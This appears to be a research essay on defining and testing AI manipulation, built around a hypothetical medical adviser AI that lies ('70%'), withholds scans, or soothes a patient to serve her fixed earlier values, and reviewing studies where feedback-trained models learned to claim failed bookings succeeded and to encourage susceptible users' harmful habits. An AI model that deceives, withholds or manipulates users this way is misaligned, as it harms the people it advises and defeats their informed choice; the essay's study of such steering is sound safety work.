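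The lie is covert, and it exploits the fact that she can't check the figure. The soothing is also covert, because she takes it for kindness and doesn't know the adviser wants her to sign. The honest report hides nothing and exploits no weakness. So the definition, unlike the incentive test, separates the honest report from the lie.

A definition that requires covertness has more trouble with open influence. The warning plays on her fear, but she can see that the adviser is trying to frighten her into accepting, just as smokers know why cigarette packets show a diseased lung. The silence isn't covert either, because she knows that the adviser is withholding the scan and why. In the half-and-half case, this silence gained the adviser half a point on average and lost her 2.5 points by her present values. The definition therefore misses a gain that the adviser makes even when she fully knows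 the adviser's policy.

The booking falls between these. She knows about the appointment but may not know that the adviser made it because people rarely cancel. Franklin and colleagues favor a broad reading of "subliminal" that would include the booking. It counts a technique as subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. This reading may cover too much, since few people know all the effects of an ordinary conversation on what they value.

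Whether manipulation has to be hidden is disputed. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but note that the victim of a guilt trip may know exactly what is going on. The adviser in the first section guilt-trips the patient openly when it dwells on how disappointed the patient's children would be.

Covertness is also difficult to measure. Asking patients whether the adviser influenced them encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system as a proxy, for example by how badly they predict its behavior. A patient who could predict that the adviser would say "70%" to anyone with a threshold of 60% would no longer believe that figure.

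### Bypassed deliberation and a benefit to the AI

Kenton and colleagues combined several philosophical accounts into a definition for AI systems that act through language. Under their definition, communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the AI and responds in a way that benefits the AI, and at least one of three things caused that response: the AI bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she was under pressure because the AI would make her worse off if she didn't do what it said.

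Each of these causes comes from an account of manipulation that is too narrow or too vague on its own. Defining manipulation as bypassing deliberation leaves it unclear what counts as bypassing. Defining it as trickery, which produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, leaves out charm and emotional blackmail, while defining it as pressure leaves out trickery. None of the six cases involves pressure, but the adviser would be applying pressure if it threatened to stop answering her questions unless she signed.

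Under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, the lie is manipulative because it gives her a faulty belief and her response benefits the adviser. The booking also counts because she never deliberates, and so does the warning, because it bypasses her deliberation. Kenton and colleagues accept that graphic images of what smoking does may bypass reason and still be good for people, but in the spirit of security engineering they would rather know about each such influence. They acknowledge that their definition is broad and may even cover a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. The definition doesn't cover the honest report, and it also misses the silence, because her 65% isn't a faulty belief and she reasons correctly from it.

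The definition does not specify what makes a state of mind faulty, and this matters for judging the soothing. If her −15 was a considered value, the adviser replaced it with a faulty −6. If it was fear, it was already faulty, and the adviser moved her from ten points away from −5 to one point away.

The condition that the response must benefit the AI is meant to separate manipulation that the AI's objective encourages from accidents. Kenton and colleagues think the condition is easier to judge for an AI than for a person, because an AI's objective function is often available. They do not require intent. The condition makes good sense for an adviser that earns a commission of one point per treatment. If the chance of success is 20%, the patient's acceptance earns the adviser a point but is worth −2 to her by U0, so checking for a benefit to the adviser draws attention to a conflict of interest.

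For an adviser with fixed values, the condition doesn't separate manipulation from good advice. The adviser's benefit is whatever the patient gains as measured by U0, so all good advice meets the condition, and the honest report meets it best. Whether the AI manipulated her then depends on whether it bypassed her judgment or left her with a faulty state of mind, which are the parts of the definition that people find hardest to apply.

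Barnhill's account, one of those that Kenton and colleagues draw on, fails more completely. It adds to the idea of trickery that the faulty state is typically not in the victim's best interests. If U0 defines the patient's interests, believing the false 70% serves them, so the lie isn't manipulation on this account.

### Harm against a baseline

Other definitions make harm the central condition. Carroll and colleagues quote one from Richens and co-authors, which says that an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it, all things considered. Applying this definition requires a baseline and a measure of how well off she is.

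If U0 is the measure and the honest report is the baseline, none of the six cases harms her. The lie, the silence, the booking, the warning and the soothing each leave her a point better off, and the honest report is the baseline itself. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the example. An adviser that maximizes U0 and predicts correctly will never choose an action that it expects to score lower on U0 than the honest report, because the honest report was always available. A harm test that uses the AI's own objective can therefore detect the AI's mistakes, but it can't detect manipulation that works as the AI predicted.

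The test gives a very different answer if it uses the values she held before the adviser acted. By those values, the lie, the silence, the booking, the warning and the soothing each leave her five points worse off than declining would, and the honest report leaves her 2.5 points better off than saying nothing. If the test used the values she ends up with, the soothing would not count as harmful, because by then accepting is worth +0.4 to her.

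The choice of baseline matters most for the silence. It leaves a patient in the 40% group five points worse off by her present values than disclosure would, but no worse off than having no adviser, because she would have accepted anyway. A hospital that tested for harm by comparing the silence with having no adviser would therefore find none.

Harm tests also pass lies that don't change the user's decision. If the true chance were 65%, an honest report would lead her to accept. An adviser that told her 90% to make sure she accepted would do her no harm by either set of values.

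### The European Union's ban

*Article 5*(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also make significant harm reasonably likely, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that each case needs its own assessment.

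The Act's test concerns people's behavior and covers an effect as well as an objective. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, interprets it as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. That avoids having to establish an AI's intentions. However, the text still includes the word "purposefully", which Franklin and colleagues connect with intent. They define intent by the system's behavior, not by anything like human thought.

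The lie easily meets most of the conditions, since it is a deceptive technique that changes what she does by depriving her of the figure she needed. The remaining condition is harm. Measured by U0, she gains a point in expectation, but a court would have no reason to use U0 or to average over outcomes. It might note that the treatment fails six times in ten and ask what a failure does to a patient. The lie probably falls under the ban if a failed treatment seriously injures her, and probably doesn't if it only wastes a month, although the remaining incentive is the same in both cases.

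The silence and the warning fit the wording less clearly. Withholding the scan makes her decision less informed, but silence that she knows about may not be a deceptive technique. The warning leaves her with all the facts, so a court would have to decide whether fear had impaired her ability to use them. The booking fits the wording even less, since she has the information and doesn't act on it. The honest report improves her ability to decide.

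A test that focuses on behavior can miss the soothing. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, argue that an AI could distort someone's preferences now and change her behavior much later. For example, an adviser might soothe its patient in January, before anyone has offered her a treatment. When she accepted the treatment in June, she would know the true chance and reason correctly from her own values, so there would be no distorted decision to point to. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending the ban to the distortion of preferences. The two tests together would cover more than either does alone, because the behavior test would catch the lie, which doesn't change her preferences, and the preference test would catch the early soothing, which doesn't change her behavior at the time.

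They also suggest a fuller meaning for "informed decision", which would require comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. This would help with the soothed patient's case, because she understands the figure correctly but doesn't understand the adviser's influence on how she now feels about it. It would also be partly circular, since it defines manipulation in terms of informed decisions and informed decisions in terms of the absence of manipulation.

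The Parliament's draft might have exempted a medical adviser, because it allowed subliminal techniques for approved therapeutic purposes if the patient gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues urge caution about this exemption because the European Medicines Agency doesn't regulate digital therapies.

Krook doubts that the Act will stop harm that builds up over weeks, months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations with a chatbot. He is concerned with chatbots that deepen a person's distress, whereas the adviser relieves it, but both work gradually and in ways that are hard to tie to any one message. Telling the patient that she is talking to an AI would not help much either. Krook cites growing evidence that such labels can increase a user's trust.

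The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* place part of the responsibility on developers. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards, such as safe design, transparency and user control, against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also confirm that the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, although this exclusion doesn't extend to testing under real-world conditions. A developer could therefore run the experiment with the −40 patient on simulated patients, even though the experiment deliberately gives the adviser a chance to deceive.

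### The same outcome whatever she wants

Another sign of manipulation is that the outcome would have been the same whatever the patient wanted. With an AI that maximizes fixed values, whether this sign appears depends on which wishes vary. Had she always counted failure as −15, U0 would count it as −15 too, the adviser would honestly report 40%, and she would decline. The outcome then seems to follow her wishes, and the lie goes undetected. Detecting it requires holding U0 at −5 while varying only her present wishes. If she now counted failure as −25, she would need to believe in a chance of about 71%, so the adviser would say 75%, and she would accept as before. If it used soothing or frightening stories instead, it would likewise soothe her for longer or find a more frightening story. But an honest report of 70% would persuade her at −15 and not at −25, so the outcome would depend on what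 she wants.

The table sets out how the six cases fare under each definition, including this last test.

| Definition | Lie | Silence | Booking | Warning | Honest report | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in preferences | no | no | no | while the fear lasts | no | yes |
| Control incentive on her choice | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Control incentive on her beliefs | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
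| Intended deception | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Covert use of weaknesses | yes | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| Bypassed or faulty judgment, with benefit to the AI | yes | no | yes | yes | no | if −15 was her considered value |
| Harm by U0 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Harm by the values she held beforehand | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Article 5(1)(a) | if failure is a significant harm | possibly | probably not | possibly | no | possibly |
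| Same outcome whatever she now wants | yes | for most patients | yes | yes | no | yes |

Judging harm by her earlier values and testing what happens when her wishes vary come closest to separating steering from honest help. Both use her present values, which the adviser's score leaves out. Varying her wishes is the better test because it also catches the unnecessary "90%" given to a patient whose true chance is 65%. If her wishes were set at −25, she would decline after hearing an honest 65%, but the adviser would still get her to accept.

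However, these tests detect steering against what she now wants, and such steering may not be wrong. If her −15 comes from panic, an adviser that gets her past the panic fails the tests, just as one that overrides a considered view does. No definition in the table distinguishes these two cases based only on what the adviser does, so the argument about paternalism has to be settled separately.

Someone also has to apply the definition. Kenton and colleagues suggest that human feedback could teach a system to avoid manipulative language, perhaps with an evaluator other than the person in the conversation, since the AI may have manipulated her. The evaluator would need the scan as well as the transcript to see that "70%" is a lie and to notice the silence. But even an evaluator with both would rate the lie above the truth if the hospital asked how well each conversation served the patient's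 fixed values.

### Whether the concept rests on a mistake

The definitions disagree so much that manipulation may not be a single thing. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, argues for this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He thinks the everyday concept depends on intuitions about free will that don't match how the world works.

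In his account, people can't predict another person's behavior in detail, and they experience this unpredictability as something in the person instead of a limit on their own knowledge. If the behavior still reliably leads to some result, they think of the person as wanting that result. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the hand but can predict the sip. People then imagine that the wanting has no cause of its own, and regard the actions it causes as free.

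On this picture, Bob manipulates Ahmed when the causes of Ahmed's action lead back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press to Bob. They would trace the patient's signature to the adviser after the lie, and to the patient after the honest report. But everyone's will has causes, and the adviser's words helped cause both signatures. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether her actions are really her own.

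He adds that "manipulation" partly expresses disapproval. People call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. The bestseller *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, has "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate". He expects that an AI that wished not to manipulate but had some other strong goal would, like people, think of whatever served the goal as helpful counsel. The adviser could describe the soothing as reassurance, and that description would be defensible judged by U0.

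Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" is one attempt to make the intuition precise. It defines an agent as something whose ends an observer can predict better than its means. Byrnes replies that this doesn't protect the ends. An AI could brainwash him into wanting paperclips above all else, and he would still be an agent in this sense if he pursued them cleverly enough. The soothed patient also still meets the definition.

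Byrnes takes seriously the objection that people manage to help each other using the same muddled concept. An early AI might acquire the same intuitions and accomplish a lot with them. But he worries that an AI with a good predictive model of people would plan with that model instead of the intuitive picture that contains the idea of manipulation. He gives the example of the moon, which seems to follow him as he walks at night. The illusion wouldn't stop him from calculating lunar trajectories at NASA, because he would use physics, not his intuitive picture.

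Byrnes's argument is more convincing about some of the six cases than others. One can ask whether the true figure is 40%, whether the adviser foresaw that she would believe 70%, whether she would have declined if she had known the truth, and whether the outcome changes with her present wishes. These are all questions about ordinary causes, and none requires an uncaused will, so his argument does not rule out a definition of the lie. But he gives good reason to doubt that the same concept can also classify the warning, the booking and the soothing, where people's judgments depend on whose decision it really was.

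John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Byrnes's essay that an exact concept of manipulation must exist. He suggested that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and passing each to a part of itself that is also a general problem solver. A part working on subgoal A could often do better by taking over another part working on subgoal B. If the parts did this all the time, the system couldn't solve anything complicated, so the parts of any working general intelligence must avoid manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this, which different systems would converge on, but he admits that his argument doesn't show what it is.

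Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a sweater before going out keeps the wish to look nice in the back of his mind, so he doesn't use a hot dryer that would shrink it. Wentworth answers that a subgoal can draw attention away from the larger goal without deleting it, and that people do get absorbed in subgoals and forget what they were for. Byrnes accepts that this happens but thinks people notice the failure afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter observes that a person trying to remember to buy food may tie a string around his finger, but wouldn't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier. People restrict how they influence their own later behavior, and this needs explaining whether or not the mind has separate parts.

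Even if Wentworth is right, his argument doesn't show that an AI with fixed values would treat its user as it treats its own parts. Suppose one part of the adviser estimates the chance of success and another tries to get good treatments accepted. If the second part could make the first report 70% for everyone, the adviser would recommend the treatment to patients with a 20% chance, losing two points by U0 for each of them. So the adviser has a reason to protect its own estimates, but it gains a point by corrupting the patient's. It could understand what it means not to manipulate someone and still have no reason, by U0, to avoid manipulating her.

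Byrnes makes a related objection to Jacob Cannell's suggestion that an AI might learn to value its own freedom from manipulation and then extend that value to people. An AI that wants paperclips will protect its goal because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation are often still finding out what they want, and unlike the AI, they care about how they find out.

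## What tests on language models show about steering

As far as anyone knows, no deployed language model maximizes the values its user held at some earlier date, so tests on today's models can't directly show how such a model would treat its user. They can show whether AI systems steer what people believe and do, and whether researchers can measure that steering separately from changes in what people want. It matters whether a test measures capability (what a system can do when told to), behavior (what it does without being told to), or incentive (what its reward makes worthwhile).

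### What people believe

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask an AI agent for advice on everyday topics such as managing money. The researchers had told the agent to steer each person toward something harmful, such as risky investments, and to hide that aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100. The 250 who used an ordinary chat window moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's aim. From the agent's third reply onward, the other 238 saw labels that named its tactics and hidden aims. They moved an average of 3.3 points.

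The agent was following instructions, so this result shows what it is able to do. The study had no honest agent for comparison, so some of the 15.3 points may come from ordinary argument. But the labels account for the 12-point difference between the groups, which suggests that much of the influence depended on people not noticing it. Labels would help less for the patient whose adviser withholds her scan, because she already knows the adviser is withholding it.

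The labels were also easier to produce than they would be outside a laboratory, because the agent had to plan its tactic before each reply and the interface displayed the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. An auditor with only a transcript would have the same trouble.

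### What people say they favor

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, an AI system or a human tried to persuade each participant to agree with a British policy proposal. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

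The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A patient might therefore have trouble noticing one false percentage among many true facts about her treatment.

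However, agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs and values. A person may come to favor a policy because she has learned what it would do, or because she now cares more about the people it would help. The scale shows the same rise either way, so it couldn't distinguish the effect of the adviser's false "70%" from the effect of the adviser's soothing.

### What people do

Actions are easier to interpret. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI system or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by just under 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so the result shows that the AI can move people to act, not that it tends to manipulate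 them.

When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. The effect on policy attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A survey of lasting preferences would have found little or no change, even though the charity already had the money. So steering can be measured separately from lasting changes in preferences by recording what people do at the time. Similarly, the adviser's influence on the patient only has to last until she has had the treatment.

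Google DeepMind researchers measured both beliefs and actions when they tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read information cards that favored one side.

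The health task resembles the patient's decision. Participants compared two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. The model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people gave up bonus money for a trial supply or asked to consult a health adviser. In the finance task, however, people who had talked to either model were more likely to stake bonus money on their investment plan. A shift in belief therefore doesn't reliably predict what someone will do, and a result from one field may not hold in another.

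This study also comes closer to measuring behavior. In the public policy task, an AI judge looked for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the model told not to deceive. The researchers gave the second model the covert goal but didn't tell it to use those tactics. The two models still did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views or their willingness to sign a petition, so counting tactics is a poor way to measure how far a system has steered someone. A count could also miss the adviser's lie, since a calmly stated false percentage doesn't clearly fit any of the eight tactics.

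### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations in which no researcher had assigned a goal. The conversations were with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and came from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments, or lead her to hand over decisions that should express her values.

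Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in some areas, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. Some users had the assistant write entire romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and said the messages weren't really them.

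These behavioral figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user values. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had acted against their own values, and in 0.048%, signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs. They think both numbers are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

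In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. An AI trained to earn those ratings could therefore be rewarded for encouraging users to give up their judgment. But this doesn't show that such training caused the conversations in the study, and the ratings reflect the user's present approval rather than her earlier values.

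### Training that rewards manipulation

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues controlled the reward by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of the tests.

In one test, a booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users gave lower ratings when it admitted the failure. The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The patient's adviser would similarly switch from lying to soothing if her fixed values penalized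 lies but not soothing.

In another test, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drinking or gambling. Most users rewarded good advice, but some gave high ratings only when the model encouraged the habit. Even when just 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage their habits while treating the other users properly. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

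A critic objected that the researchers had told the model which users were easy to manipulate, since the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Micah Carroll conceded that this was a poor design choice but denied that it had made manipulation easier to learn. He argued that calling a user gullible should make a safety-trained model more careful, and that the model couldn't tell from the label what the user would reward.

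Williams and colleagues also ran follow-up tests without the label. In one, the only clue was the user's favorite color, and the model learned which color marked the susceptible users. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest. These results answer much of the objection. But half the users in the follow-up tests were susceptible, so the tests don't show that a model could pick out susceptible users who were unlabelled and made up only 2% of the total.

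Later work has weakened another part of the case. Because their own users were simulated, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and co-authors, as supporting evidence from real people. That paper reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing evaluators who were short of time, but not better at the tasks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of those findings. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but it remains unclear how readily ordinary training produces misleading behavior toward real people.

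### Sycophancy and overruling

The therapist model encouraged the drinking its users already wanted to do. This sycophancy serves a person's present wishes at the expense of her longer-term interests. An AI that treats her values as fixed can fail in the opposite way, by overriding her present wishes for the sake of earlier ones.

Suppose the patient's treatment has a 40% chance of success and she is inclined to refuse it. A sycophantic adviser might say "20%" so that she feels sure of her decision. An adviser that maximizes her fixed values would say "70%". A test only for excessive agreement would catch the first adviser but might score the second well for disagreeing with her.

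The therapist model's training rewarded high ratings, not the user's well-being. Yet when Williams and colleagues let the model reason in private before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive her for her supposed benefit. This reasoning sounds paternalistic, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. A test of an AI with fixed values should therefore look at how its advice changes when the user changes, whatever reasons it gives.

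### An experiment on the remaining incentive

Experimenters could adapt the therapist study for this purpose by changing the reward. Before any contact with the assistant, each simulated patient would answer questions about hypothetical treatments. The experimenters would fit a utility function to her answers and freeze it. During training, the assistant would see the treatment's true chance of success, p, and talk to the patient, who would then accept or decline. The assistant's reward would be 15p − 5 if she accepted and zero if she declined, regardless of what she thought of the conversation.

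A language model could write the patient's side of the conversation while a formula made her decision, so the experimenters would always know what she believed and how much she minded failure. They would also need to check that the frozen function assigned failure a value of −5 and did not include a fear she already had. Otherwise, fixed values might appear safe only because the experiment had failed to create a conflict.

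The patients' present wishes should differ from the fixed values in both directions. A patient who now counts failure as only −2 will accept any treatment with a chance of success above one sixth. If the chance is 20%, she accepts, although accepting is worth −2 by her fixed values. The assistant therefore gains two points by persuading her that the chance is 10%, because she then refuses.

| How she now counts failure | True chance | After an honest report | Lie that raises the fixed score | Lie that would please her |
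|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 40% | accepts | none | "70%" |
| −15 | 40% | declines | "70%", gains 1 | "20%" |
| −15 | 70% | accepts | none | "90%" |
| −2 | 20% | accepts | "10%", gains 2 | "40%" |

For comparison, the experimenters would train a second assistant on the patient's approval. The fixed-values assistant should exaggerate the chance to a reluctant patient and understate it to an eager one, while the approval-trained assistant should do the reverse. This difference could distinguish steering toward earlier values from sycophancy. The experiment would also identify an assistant that had only learned to promote treatments, because it would exaggerate the chance to every patient. A third assistant, whose reward didn't depend on the patient's choice, would show how much the training process itself reduces honesty.

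Half of the patients who act on −15 should say they mind failure no more than before but are panicking. The other half should say a friend's illness changed their minds. Other patients should make a different kind of mistake, such as halving every percentage they hear.

After each conversation, the experimenters would record the figure the assistant gave, which scan results it left out, what the patient then believed, how much failure then counted for her, and what she chose. Separate measurements would show whether the assistant had changed her beliefs, her values or only her action. To test for withholding, they could reuse the case where half the patients have a 90% chance and half have 40%, since saying nothing in that case scores half a point more than full disclosure.

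If false figures increased only where the table predicts a gain, and in the predicted direction, the remaining incentive would have shaped the assistant's behavior. The evidence would be stronger if the size of the lie also varied with the patient's threshold. If false figures became equally common where they brought no gain, a general loss of honesty would be the more likely explanation.

The assistant might instead keep its figures accurate while more patients accepted at 40%. The experimenters would then have to check what else had changed. If the assistant left out the scan or soothed patients until they minded failure less, it would have found another way to steer them. But if it calmed the panicking patients by explaining the true figure well, the incentive would have produced good advice. To find out whether the assistant preferred honesty or merely found it effective, the experimenters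 could make honest explanations work less often and see whether it switched to lying.

No change would be the hardest result to interpret. Lying earns a point by design, so an absence of lies couldn't show that the incentive was missing. The assistant might never have tried lying. The experimenters could start again from a version that lies in, say, one conversation in twenty. If that version stopped lying even though lying earned more reward, its earlier safety training would probably be the reason.

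If the reward alone determines what the assistant does, it should lie as often to the panicking patients as to those who had changed their minds. If it lied less to the patients who had changed their minds, then it had kept some respect for patients' present wishes from its earlier training, despite the fixed reward.

About 600 conversations of each kind would usually be enough to detect an increase in false figures from 2% to 5%. The experimenters would also need to repeat the whole training several times, since the assistant might learn a lie in one run that it doesn't learn in another. They should test the finished assistant on patients like those it trained with. In the comments on *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an online post about the therapist study, one of the researchers expected tests that included users' profiles to catch some of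 the harmful behavior but probably not all of it.

Of the studies described here, the one by Williams and colleagues is closest to this design, but its reward was the user's rating during the conversation. Emmons and colleagues used a fixed reward in a simulated shop where the assistant gained by hiding products, but their simulation used formulas instead of language models.

Experimenters determine how easily simulated patients are misled, so the experiment would not measure how often real people would believe the lies. A version with real participants could use the fictitious supplements and small bonuses from Akbulut and colleagues. Participants would state their priorities a week in advance. Some would then change their minds, but the assistant would still advise them according to their original priorities. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the deception and ask each participant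 which set of priorities she would have wanted the assistant to follow.
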